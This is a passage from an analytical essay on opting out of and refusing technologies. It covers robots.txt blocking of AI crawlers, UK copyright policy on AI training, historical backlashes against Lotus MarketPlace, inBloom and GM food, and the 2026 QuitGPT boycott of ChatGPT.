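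A robots.txt file cannot stop a crawler whose operator ignores it. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) notes that compliance is voluntary and that ignoring the file is not clearly illegal. Site owners also can't single out a crawler they have never heard of, and blocking crawlers on one site doesn't protect copies of its pages elsewhere.

A site's owner can use its terms of use to say in ordinary language that search engines are welcome but not AI developers, or that researchers may copy pages but not companies. The terms may also give the owner grounds to sue, but crawlers mostly ignore them.

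Machine-readable refusals have more legal force in the European Union. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which is usually read to include AI training, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. The details are unsettled, as Lawenda (2026) explains in *Who sets the consent signal?* Courts disagree about whether a statement in ordinary language is enough, and in 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not enough.

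### From 1% to a quarter of the best sources

Site owners began to block AI crawlers in large numbers in 2023, after OpenAI and Google announced the names of their crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) tracked the change across 14,000 web domains that had supplied three open training sets, including C4 and Dolma. They used monthly copies of each site from the Internet Archive and measured the text in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. They counted a site's tokens as restricted if the site's robots.txt file completely blocked at least one crawler run by an AI developer or a web archive.

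Owners had restricted about 1% of the tokens in the three training sets by mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained sources, the restricted share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among the news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%. Terms of use were stricter, limiting crawling or AI use in some way for about 45% of C4.

Many site owners failed to block some of the organisations they meant to block. Of the sites that blocked at least one of these organisations, 91.5% blocked OpenAI but only 52.2% blocked Meta. Another 4.5% of sites had blocked crawler names that Anthropic did not recognise as its own, but had placed no restrictions on its real crawler.

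*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who respects every refusal is therefore left with a less reliable mix of news. This gives publishers more bargaining power, but it also does some harm to the people who use the resulting model.

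### Who wrote the refusal

The latest measurements cover ordinary websites as well as prominent ones. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled 3,445,751 Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites and found that between 0.70% (Germany) and 3.82% (the Czech Republic) opted out of AI training. Popular sites opted out much more often, including 31.3% of the German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular. The figures for ordinary sites are probably a little low because Lawenda's lists came from Common Crawl, a public web archive whose crawler obeys robots.txt and so misses sites that block it. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% of the sites on the Slovak list.

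Many site owners who appear to refuse AI training never made that choice. Default settings from website platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs, almost all of them through the online shop platform Shoptet. In late summer 2026, Shoptet began adding a line to its shops' robots.txt files that allows search and disallows AI training, which stays in place unless the shopkeeper changes it. Without that line, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84%, close to Germany's. Across the platforms in the study, opt-outs that were on by default covered 60% to 95% of sites, while those that owners had to switch on covered at most 2.1%.

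Objection could be much more common than Firefox's 1% suggests, and Shoptet's much higher figure could include shopkeepers who are indifferent. Lawenda calls the Shoptet arrangement "delegated consent". Some shopkeepers may be grateful for it, but others might prefer AI models to have information about their products and may not realise that Shoptet has decided for them.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can go further than robots.txt by refusing to deliver a page to a crawler. Cloudflare (2026) announced that, from 15 September, it would by default block training crawlers on new domains' pages with advertisements, while still allowing search crawlers. Some crawlers collect pages for both search and training. According to Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules*, customers who choose to block training will also block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot, so a site that refuses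 to train Google's models may disappear from Google's search results.

A site that blocks only AI crawlers can still lose human readers. PPC Land reports research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The drop also appeared in people's browsing records, so it was not just due to fewer bot visits.

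### Which crawlers obey

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt by setting up websites and watching what visited. Seven crawlers did, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Apple. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, requested the file and then ignored it. The study also tested 23 crawlers that fetch pages for third-party AI assistants. Only one read the file and obeyed it, and 20 never requested it.

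The large developers' training crawlers therefore mostly complied with sites' restrictions, and most violations came from programs that fetch a page when a user asks a question. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that in August 2025 Cloudflare documented the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared one. TollBit, which brokers licences between publishers and AI companies, has put non-compliance among AI page fetchers in Europe at 15%, although it stands to gain commercially when publishers worry about scraping. In June 2026 the UK news industry backed a law against deceptive scraping (Tobitt, 2026), following a similar attempt in New York state.

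Even perfect compliance would protect pages only from future crawls. The text in C4 was crawled in April 2019, so blocking AI crawlers in 2023 did not remove a site's pages from it, and developers can keep training on their existing copies. Deleting a page also does not change a model already trained on it, because the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, stay the same until the developer retrains it. According to *Data Leverage*, the success of a deletion strike therefore depends partly on whether regulators can force companies to retrain or delete their models. The US Federal Trade Commission forced such a deletion in 2021, when it made a company delete both its customers' photos and the face-recognition models it had trained on them.

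### Britain's copyright default

In December 2024 the UK government consulted on four options for copyright law and AI training (DLA Piper, 2026). Parliament could leave the law unchanged, require a licence in every case, allow data mining with no opt-out, or allow data mining unless the rights holder opted out, supported by new transparency rules. The government preferred the last option, which would have left it to creators to refuse.

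Only 3% of the more than 10,000 people who responded to the UK government's consultation supported its plan for an opt-out copyright exemption for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Respondents chose to take part, and people with work to protect had the most reason to, so the result doesn't measure British opinion as a whole. But it showed ministers that their plan had very little support among people who cared enough to respond.

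Creators also had allies in Parliament. The two Houses sent a data bill back and forth over AI and copyright until the government agreed to publish an economic assessment and a report by 18 March 2026 (Slaughter and May, 2026). On that date, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government no longer had a preferred option. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did not endorse any of the four policy options, and the law firm Osborne Clarke notes that all of them remain under consideration.

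The creators had won a delay. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked the government to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. In August, the government responded by committing to look at best practice. In October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee for culture and media, was still trying to find out which minister was responsible. In her letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), she notes that the government has yet to set out what regulatory action it intends to take while the technology "continues to develop at pace". The same month, a leaked plan showed that Australia was considering a similar opt-out, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

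### Sora's characters

OpenAI changed its default for copyrighted characters within days of launching the Sora video app. Just before the launch on 30 September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that studios and other rights holders would have to opt out if they did not want their characters to appear in users' videos. Users quickly filled the app with famous cartoon characters. On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog that rights holders would get more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in that Sora already used for real people's likenesses. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, responded that OpenAI, not rights holders, was responsible for preventing infringement.

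In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The arrangement ended because OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora.

A few studios had advantages that thousands of British illustrators lacked. Their characters were easy to recognize in Sora's videos, they could afford to sue, and OpenAI wanted their business. An illustrator whose drawings are among millions in a training set may never be able to show that a particular image was derived from her work. But the studios also gained less than it seemed, because Altman's opt-in covered only the characters users could generate and didn't restrict which films OpenAI could train on. Later that October, a Japanese trade body representing publishers and studios wrote to OpenAI to ask it to stop training on its members' work without permission.

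### Artists who stay out

Keith Haring left one of his last works, *Unfinished Painting*, incomplete to represent how AIDS interrupts lives. In late 2023, long after Haring died of the disease, someone used generative AI to finish the painting and posted the result, and other people objected.

For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), Taylor, Mire and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States, whose work ranged from fan fiction and illustration to crochet and musical theatre. Eight never used generative AI, six rarely did, and one sometimes did. Nine disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it. Use did not always match opinion. One craft artist never used it but felt neutral about it, while a fan fiction writer who strongly disliked it rarely used it. The researchers recruited through Reddit and Twitter, so these numbers describe only those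 interviewed, not queer artists in general.

The artists saw their work as something they made with and for other people, and thought generative AI broke those connections, partly by making it easier to exploit workers. They refused to use it or contribute to its development. A few uses did appeal to them, such as making strange pictures with surreal image models. Taylor and colleagues describe their non-use as collective resistance that takes continuing work, rather than a simple preference.

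Artists can keep work out of AI training by never posting it online, but then people can't find it there either. Some fan fiction writers have taken their stories off the public web for this reason, which also hides them from new readers. The loss can be greater for queer artists than for a shop or a newspaper, because queer artists use art to find one another and to preserve a history that formal archives often leave out. Both uses depend on strangers being able to see the work.

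## Consumer backlash before AI: GM food, Lotus MarketPlace and inBloom

### Lotus MarketPlace: Households

People have also withheld data from a product before it went on sale. In 1990, the spreadsheet maker Lotus Development and the credit bureau Equifax announced Lotus MarketPlace: Households, a CD-ROM database of names, addresses and marketing information on 120 million American consumers. For $695, any small business with a personal computer could have made the kind of mailing list that large direct marketers already bought.

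Many of the people who objected used computers themselves, and they shared Lotus's address by email and in online discussion groups. About 30,000 people asked Lotus to remove them from the database, roughly one in 4,000 of those listed. That is a far smaller share than the 1% of Firefox users who turned off all its AI features, but opting out of the Lotus database took more effort, because people had to hear about an unreleased product and then contact its maker. The requests were awkward to honour because Lotus could leave a name off the next disc but could not delete it from discs already sold.

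Lotus and Equifax chose to cancel the product on 23 January 1991, about two months before its planned release. Their announcement, which TELECOM Digest reproduced, cited public concern, misunderstanding of the product, and the unexpected cost of fully addressing privacy. Lotus's president, Jim Manzi, said the partners couldn't ignore "the volume and tenor" of the concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lotus and Equifax Dump Consumer Data Project* (1991). Lotus had an established software business to protect, and its customers were computer users. It also stopped shipping a companion database about businesses.

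The trade in consumer lists continued without Lotus. In 2000, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2000) ruled against Trans Union, another credit bureau, over marketing lists compiled from credit files. Equifax's *Privacy Statement* (2026) still describes how the company collects, uses and shares personal data about people in the United States. The 30,000 people who objected had stopped a cheap version that anyone could buy, but companies could still trade such data among themselves, where the people listed were less likely to notice.

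### inBloom

inBloom had much more money and political support than Lotus's database, and it closed about a year after its public launch. The Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation put $100 million into a central store for the records that American schools keep in separate and often incompatible systems. Teachers would see a pupil's results in one place, and software companies could build learning apps that used the data if a state or school district allowed it. Nine states with more than 11 million pupils became partners, as Kamisar (2014) reported in *InBloom Sputters Amid Concerns About Privacy of Student Data*.

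*The Legacy of inBloom* (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017) draws on interviews with 18 people involved in the project or the fight against it. The best-known opponent was Leonie Haimson, who ran the New York group Class Size Matters and had attacked the plan since 2011. She warned parents that inBloom would store their children's names, photographs, test scores, and disciplinary and health records. Opponents feared that companies would use the records to sell products, and that a bad school record could harm a child's prospects years later. About 150 people came to a meeting Haimson organised in April 2013, but nobody came from inBloom or the Gates Foundation.

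Because inBloom's customers were states and school districts, parents could not cancel it themselves but could pressure the officials they elected. Louisiana's schools superintendent withdrew that April after protests, and by the end of May, Georgia, Kentucky and Delaware had said they would not take part. In Jefferson County, Colorado, voters who were also angry about a tax increase elected three new school board members, who opposed the local pilot. By November, only three of the nine states remained.

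New York had made inBloom central to its plans and tied federal grants to participation. About 40 districts asked to leave even if it meant losing the money. A group of parents sued the state and lost in February 2014, but in March the legislature added a clause to the state budget barring the state from sharing identifiable pupil data with services like inBloom. In April, inBloom announced it would close.

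Bulger and colleagues put much of the blame on poor communication and on the public's low tolerance for risk and uncertainty. Haimson told Education Week (2017) that the study rested on false assumptions that made parents look irrational, and that she wanted evidence of better learning before schools shared data on this scale. Bulger and colleagues disclose that one of them used to work for a company with a $31 million contract for New York's education data portal, and that the study's publisher had received Gates Foundation money. Their own interviews support Haimson's demand for evidence. The communications director of New York's education department recalled going to meeting after meeting and asking what the system did and how a teacher would use it. If he couldn't find out, parents had good reason to doubt the benefits.

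State legislators introduced more than 400 bills on pupil privacy after the inBloom dispute, and by 2017 more than 300 organisations had signed a voluntary pledge. But companies were already storing and sharing the same kinds of records, and in 2014 FunnyMonkey's *Follow Up Thoughts On inBloom Panel at Privacy Academy and CSA Congress* named Infinite Campus, Clever and several others. Private firms expanded further after inBloom closed. Bulger said in Campus Technology's *Autopsy for the Failure That Was inBloom* (2017) that most current education platforms would fail the tests critics had applied to inBloom.

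In December 2024, a hacker broke into PowerSchool, whose software serves 50 million American pupils, according to Peetz Stephens's *What Schools Should Know About the PowerSchool Data Breach* (2025). Tom's Guide reported in *More than 70 million students and teachers had their personal data stolen* that the hacker claimed to have data on 62.4 million pupils. In New York, where the legislature had shut inBloom out, the State Education Department's *PowerSchool data breach* (2025) advised schools to check their own log files, because some had found that their logs contradicted what PowerSchool told them. Closing inBloom did not keep pupils' records out of large central databases, though inBloom might have been more secure than PowerSchool or might have suffered the same theft.

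### GM food and the supermarkets

In 1996, American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale. Most of the GM soybeans and maize could survive a weedkiller or produce their own insecticide, which helped farmers but gave shoppers little reason to want them. Exporters shipped GM and ordinary soybeans mixed together, and food manufacturers used soya in many processed products, so European shoppers could eat GM ingredients without choosing to.

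*Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) traces opposition to GM crops to the United States in the 1970s, before the crops existed. In Britain it grew quickly from late 1996, when Friends of the Earth, Greenpeace and the Soil Association, which promotes organic farming, became more involved. Campaigners talked about "Frankenfoods", singled out the American company Monsanto, and urged people to stop buying GM food and shops to stop selling it. The public was already worried about food after the British government said in March 1996, following years of reassurance, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 53% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France, according to European surveys reproduced in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018).

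British supermarkets had both the power and strong reasons to take GM ingredients off the shelves. A chain puts its name on own-brand food, so customers blame the chain if they stop trusting the ingredients. *Farm inputs under pressure from the European food industry* (Levidow and Bijman, 2002) argues that own brands made retailers more vulnerable to consumers' concerns. The sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro also point to the structure of the market. Four retailers had over 70% of British grocery sales, according to *Reading Summaries (9)* (2017), which summarises their research. Each was large enough to dictate terms to suppliers, but had to worry that customers would go to the other three.

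The frozen food chain Iceland announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Other retailers were indifferent at first, according to Iceland's account in GMWatch's *GM food was "foisted on consumers with no real understanding"*, but by 1999 every British supermarket chain had promised to do the same. Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer joined Carrefour of France, Migros of Switzerland and others in a consortium to buy non-GM soya and maize. Working together gave them a common standard, so they did not have to compete over whose food had the least GM content. Most did not charge shoppers extra.

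The supermarkets' decision led food manufacturers to change their recipes, grain dealers to look for non-GM supplies, and some farmers outside Europe to avoid GM seed in case they couldn't sell the crop. American soya exports to Europe fell from $2.1 billion in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 1999, according to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*, although soya prices also fell in those years. Many food companies acted because they expected to lose customers, so the campaign did not need most shoppers to change what they bought.

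Supermarkets were less strict about animal feed. Livestock eat most of the world's soya and maize, and keeping GM and non-GM crops apart on that scale was difficult and expensive. A few chains promised meat from animals raised on non-GM feed, but Iceland and most of its rivals came to accept GM feed.

### The moratorium and the labels

Campaigners also used the European Union's approval process, in which officials from each member state could object to a new GM crop or ask for more data. Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg were already cautious, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth helped officials from these countries find scientists and papers that cast doubt on the companies' applications, some of which were thin. In 1998, the requests for more information halted approvals, creating a de facto moratorium. The French government, which had supported the technology as recently as 1997,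 pushed in 1999 to suspend all new approvals.

The EU resumed approvals in 2004, after it had tightened its labelling rules. The earlier rules covered only food in which a test could detect GM material. The new rules covered all food and feed made from GM crops, including the oils and additives that some retailers already labelled, but not meat from animals that had eaten GM feed. The labels were meant to let shoppers choose, but many companies had already removed GM ingredients to avoid having to declare them, so there was little labelled food to choose or refuse. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain.

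### Why the same crops spread in America

By 2006, almost 90% of the American soya crop and 60% of the maize crop were GM, and most Americans ate some of it every day in processed food. *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) attributes the difference to the structure and culture of the food business. The four largest American food retailers had only 27% of grocery sales, so a campaign that won over one of them would have changed much less. American supermarkets also tended to side with manufacturers and biotechnology companies against labels. American shoppers cared more about price and convenience and trusted regulators more. The regulators generally assessed the finished food and did not treat genetic engineering as a reason for extra scrutiny.

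Because Britain and the United States differed in all these ways, comparing them cannot show how much the concentration of retailers mattered. Potatoes are a better test, because the regulators and the public were the same as for American soya. Monsanto's GM potato had reached a reasonably wide market when restaurant and catering chains told farmers they were worried about campaigns over their french fries, and farmers stopped growing it. A few chains with brands to protect bought a large share of the potatoes and had the same kind of power over farmers as British supermarkets had over their suppliers. This supports Schurman and Munro's explanation, although french fries are also easier to campaign against than soya oil in biscuits.

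### Gene editing in 2026

European restrictions on the older GM crops have lasted, but the EU has relaxed its rules for gene editing, a newer method that changes a plant's DNA at chosen points, often without adding genes from another species. On 17 June 2026, the EU adopted a regulation that exempts plants from most GM rules if breeders could have produced the same changes by conventional methods (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). From 2028, companies will be able to sell these plants without prior authorisation or a risk assessment, according to Meunier (2026, *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg*). Seed bags will carry a label, but food will not.

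Thirty organisations from across the food and farming industries supported the change in FoodDrinkEurope's *European agri-food coalition welcomes adoption of NGT Regulation* (2026). England already allows unlabelled gene-edited food, and a court heard a challenge to its rules in May, according to Portas's *Meet your new gene edited food* (2026).

If campaigners are right to call these plants "new GMOs", this is a case of displacement, in which a refused technology returns under another name. That description fits better if people were refusing any genetic engineering of their food than if they were refusing the particular crops of the 1990s. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) notes that plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce known insecticides cannot qualify for the exemption. Those were the main traits of the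 crops that supermarkets rejected in 1999.

### Juma and the costs of delay

Refusing a technology can also do harm. In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), the Harvard scholar Calestous Juma argues that disputes over health, morals or the environment often conceal economic interests. He says in Genetic Literacy Project's *Why people oppose innovations like GMOs* (2016) that people resist losing income, identity, power or their view of the world, not simply novelty. When mechanical refrigeration threatened the natural ice trade, for example, a debate began about whether refrigerated food was safe. According to TWAS's *Innovation and its enemies*, Juma sees similar interests behind resistance to GM crops, including those of farmers with close ties to the pesticide industry.

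inBloom partly fits this argument. Companies that managed pupils' records for schools did not want a central store to come between them and their customers' data, and one expert told Bulger and colleagues that inBloom was already dying because these companies would not support it. With GM food, organic producers stood to gain from the campaign, and the Soil Association helped to run it. But the supermarkets that made the crucial decision could sell either kind of food and were not protecting an old product from a new one. Economic interests help explain who campaigned, but they do not explain why the supermarkets agreed.

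Juma's claim that the fear was unfounded is better supported. Extensive scientific reviews have found no harm to human health from GM crops. British opposition rose by 20 percentage points in three years although no one had discovered that the food was dangerous, and BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering. Mohorčich cites George Gaskell's research, which found that opposition rose more where newspaper coverage had increased most, whether or not the coverage was negative.

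The best-known estimate of the cost concerns Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to produce beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. Severe vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill young children. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, calculated that India had lost at least 1.4 million life years in the decade after 2002 because farmers were not growing the rice. (The measure includes years lost to illness as well as early death.)

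They also estimated how large the government's other worries must have been to justify the delay. Health benefits minus programme costs came to $2.76 billion. In their model, a government should wait only if the additional costs it fears are above a threshold:

*threshold = net benefit × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h)*

Here μ is the discount rate, about 3% a year, and q is the chance that the fears prove unfounded, which Wesseler and Zilberman set at one half. They set h, the rate at which decisive information arrives, at 0.1, which means an average wait of ten years. The fraction comes to 0.61, so the threshold is about $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year. They call this an indicator of the opposition's economic power.

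The $1.7 billion is inferred from the delay, so a delay with any other cause would also count as evidence of the opposition's power. The estimate of 1.4 million lost life years assumes that farmers could have had the rice in 2002. A prototype existed by 1999, but developers later produced lines with more beta-carotene, and each year that the rice was not ready would reduce the estimated loss by about 200,000 life years before discounting. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, answered their critics and maintained that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years. Even if opponents caused only a tenth of the loss originally estimated, that would be 140,000 life years, lost mostly by poor children in India who had not refused anything. European shoppers gave up very little when their supermarkets switched to ordinary soya.

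### Control and labelling

Many opponents objected for reasons that safety tests could not address. Schurman and Munro (2010), in *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies*, describe a movement that acted on its members' values and on a political analysis of how the technology would affect society. "No Patents on Life" was one of its most visible campaigns. In 1995 the European Parliament rejected a proposed law on biotechnology patents by 240 votes to 188, but it passed a modified version two years later. Campaigners also objected that a few companies would control seeds and that mixed shipments took away people's choice. Levidow and Bijman suggest that shoppers were in effect voting on farming methods because they had no clear democratic procedure for doing so.

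British sales of GM tomato paste offer some evidence that fear of genetic engineering was not the main obstacle from the start. In 1996, the British company Zeneca sold the paste in red cans labelled "genetically altered", although the law did not require a label. It outsold every competitor that summer, only months after the BSE announcement. The paste was cheaper than its rivals, but shoppers also knew what they were buying and could easily choose another brand. Opposition grew much faster once unlabelled GM soya began arriving mixed with conventional soya.

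But labelling and control can't have been the only objections. When supermarkets removed GM ingredients, people who had been happy to buy the paste lost that choice too. Opposition to Golden Rice is even harder to explain this way. Its developers planned to provide the technology free of charge, the benefit would go to the people who ate the rice, and its yellow colour would make it easy to recognise. Greenpeace still opposed it, partly because it saw the rice as a way for the industry to win acceptance for other GM crops.

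## Backlash and boycotts against AI products

A boycott can threaten a company's sales, as the campaign against GM food did. It can also attract press coverage that harms the company's reputation with investors, staff and future customers. Brayden King, who studies protests against companies at Northwestern University, calls the first effect market disruption and the second mediated disruption.

### One boycott in four

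King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, analysed American boycotts of listed companies that began between 1990 and 2005 and appeared in at least one of five national newspapers. He found 133 boycotts with 189 targets, and had enough data to analyse 177 of the targets. To estimate the damage to a company's market value, he compared its share price with what the wider market would predict:

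*abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)*

Here α and β describe how the share had moved relative to the market over 239 earlier days. King added up the abnormal returns for the day the boycott was announced and the day after, leaving out companies that had other major news at the time, such as an earnings report.

Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that share prices fell by an average of half a percent after a boycott was announced and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. Demonstrations and celebrity support brought a boycott more coverage but had no effect on the initial fall. Large companies were more vulnerable, and companies with money to spare were less vulnerable. Investors at first gave companies ranked as widely admired the benefit of the doubt, but boycotts of those companies attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of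 unranked ones.

About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession. In 2001, for example, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to raise its budget for minority spending by 35%. Burger King conceded less in 1990, when Christian campaigners objected to the television programmes it sponsored. After two months it bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, call such statements prosocial claims and study how boycotted companies use them to defend their image.

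King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of press coverage, especially if their reputation had already fallen. Part of this link may arise because companies that have behaved badly attract reporters and may also have more reason to concede. Every boycott in the sample had reached a national newspaper, so the success rate for all boycotts is probably lower than one in four.

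Lost sales seem to matter less than boycotters hope. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King says the typical boycott has little effect on revenue. People keep buying out of habit, and some boycotters were never customers, like animal-rights activists who boycott KFC. He found that media attention predicted success better than the number of petition signatures. He also suggested that companies might do better to wait, because so many boycotts now compete for attention.

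### QuitGPT

The QuitGPT campaign began in early 2026 over political donations. Public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fundraising committee (super PAC) that supports Donald Trump. Campaigners also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened résumés with a tool that used an OpenAI model. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported that more than 17,000 people had said on the campaign's website that they had cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions or would do so.

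Later in February the organisers claimed more than 700,000 pledges, a figure nobody had independently verified, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*. The organisers said the boycott would continue until OpenAI's leaders promised to stop funding Trump, the Republican Party and the technology industry's super PACs.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, then gave the campaign a much bigger issue. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and hours later OpenAI announced that it would supply the Pentagon's classified network. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,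 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said the agreement included the same core limits Anthropic had wanted. Some users accused him of opportunism because he had earlier supported Anthropic's position.

By 2 March, QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. That figure combined people who had cancelled, shared boycott messages or signed up on the website (Farrant, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, 2026). Within days the organisers were claiming 2.5 million, which also included pledges and social media posts (Fox 4, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, 2026). In April they claimed more than four million, which The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026) describes as petition signatures. The campaign clearly grew, but none of these totals shows how many people cancelled, because they could include someone who shared a post and kept paying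 for ChatGPT.

OpenAI responded quickly. On 2 March, Altman wrote that the company should not have rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. QuitGPT's supporters demonstrated outside OpenAI's headquarters the next day. OpenAI kept the deal but amended the contract to add safeguards against surveillance of Americans. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) says that the safeguards left several obvious loopholes. The value of this restriction on deployment therefore depends on contract wording that OpenAI's critics did not trust.

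### What the uninstall figures measured

The most quoted number from the boycott comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app usage. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February compared with the day before, to nearly four times as many. Lee does not say how many uninstalls there were, so the increase does not show what share of users left.

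The rise in uninstalls was far above the average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days. The effect lasted more than a day, with uninstalls averaging three times their earlier level from 28 February to 3 March.

Use of ChatGPT fell much less. The number of Americans using the app dropped by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but people may use it less at weekends. Compared with the previous week, daily users were down only 2%. Lee also reports a 17% fall in visits to the website, but that compares a Sunday with a Monday. Removing the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and people who removed it could still use ChatGPT in a browser.

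In June, Sensor Tower reported that ChatGPT had reached one billion monthly app users, 62% more than a year earlier. The same month, *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market had fallen to 46.4% on 31 May, with Google's Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%. ChatGPT lost market share while gaining users because the market was growing even faster. Claude's monthly users grew 640% in a year, from a much smaller base.

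### What the boycott could have cost

A generous estimate of the lost revenue assumes that all 1.5 million people in QuitGPT's March total had paid $20 a month and stayed away for a year:

*1,500,000 × $20 × 12 = $360 million*

*How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in late 2025 and that the company was aiming for about $30 billion in 2026. A loss of $360 million would be at most 1.8% of the lower figure and 1.2% of the higher one. A few people may have cancelled a more expensive plan, but many others counted in the boycott's total had probably only shared a message, and some of those who cancelled would have left anyway. Even if all four million participants claimed in April had cancelled, the loss would have been $960 million, less than 5% of $20 billion.

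The boycott had little effect on OpenAI's total revenue, and Alberto calls it a rounding error. But to judge OpenAI's decision to keep its Pentagon contract, the lost revenue should be compared with the value of that contract, which Quiroz-Gutierrez puts at up to $200 million. Losing about 830,000 subscribers for a year would have cost OpenAI that much, so the boycott could conceivably have cost more than the contract was worth. OpenAI may have kept the deal because it hoped for more government work. It had also just seen the government label Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

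OpenAI fits King's description of a vulnerable target in some ways, since it is large and constantly in the news. But it had no listed shares in March, so worried investors could not push down a public share price. QuitGPT's organisers told The New Arab that they had reduced OpenAI's market value, but nobody could test that claim by King's method. Caswell (2026) reported in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that by June OpenAI was considering a stock market listing and the campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT.

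### Other reasons for leaving ChatGPT

It is difficult to work out how much the boycott achieved because several other things happened around the same time, including the publicity around Anthropic. Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on 27 February, when OpenAI's deal was at most a few hours old, and by another 51% the next day. Some people were probably rewarding Anthropic for its refusal, or had only just heard of Claude. Claude was already in the App Store's top ten after Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. On Saturday 28 February it became the most downloaded app in the United States, with ChatGPT close behind, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

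ChatGPT's rivals had also been improving. Before the Pentagon deal, ChatGPT's share of the American market for mobile AI apps had already fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026. Over the same period, Gemini grew from 14.7% to 25.2%, and Elon Musk's Grok grew from 1.6% to 15.2%. The QuitGPT campaign is unlikely to explain Grok's rise, because it strongly advised people against using Grok. The 46.4% reported in June comes from a different measure, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT lost share faster after February. The sudden fourfold jump in uninstalls is better evidence that the Pentagon deal drove people away, because improvements in rival products are unlikely to cause such an abrupt change.

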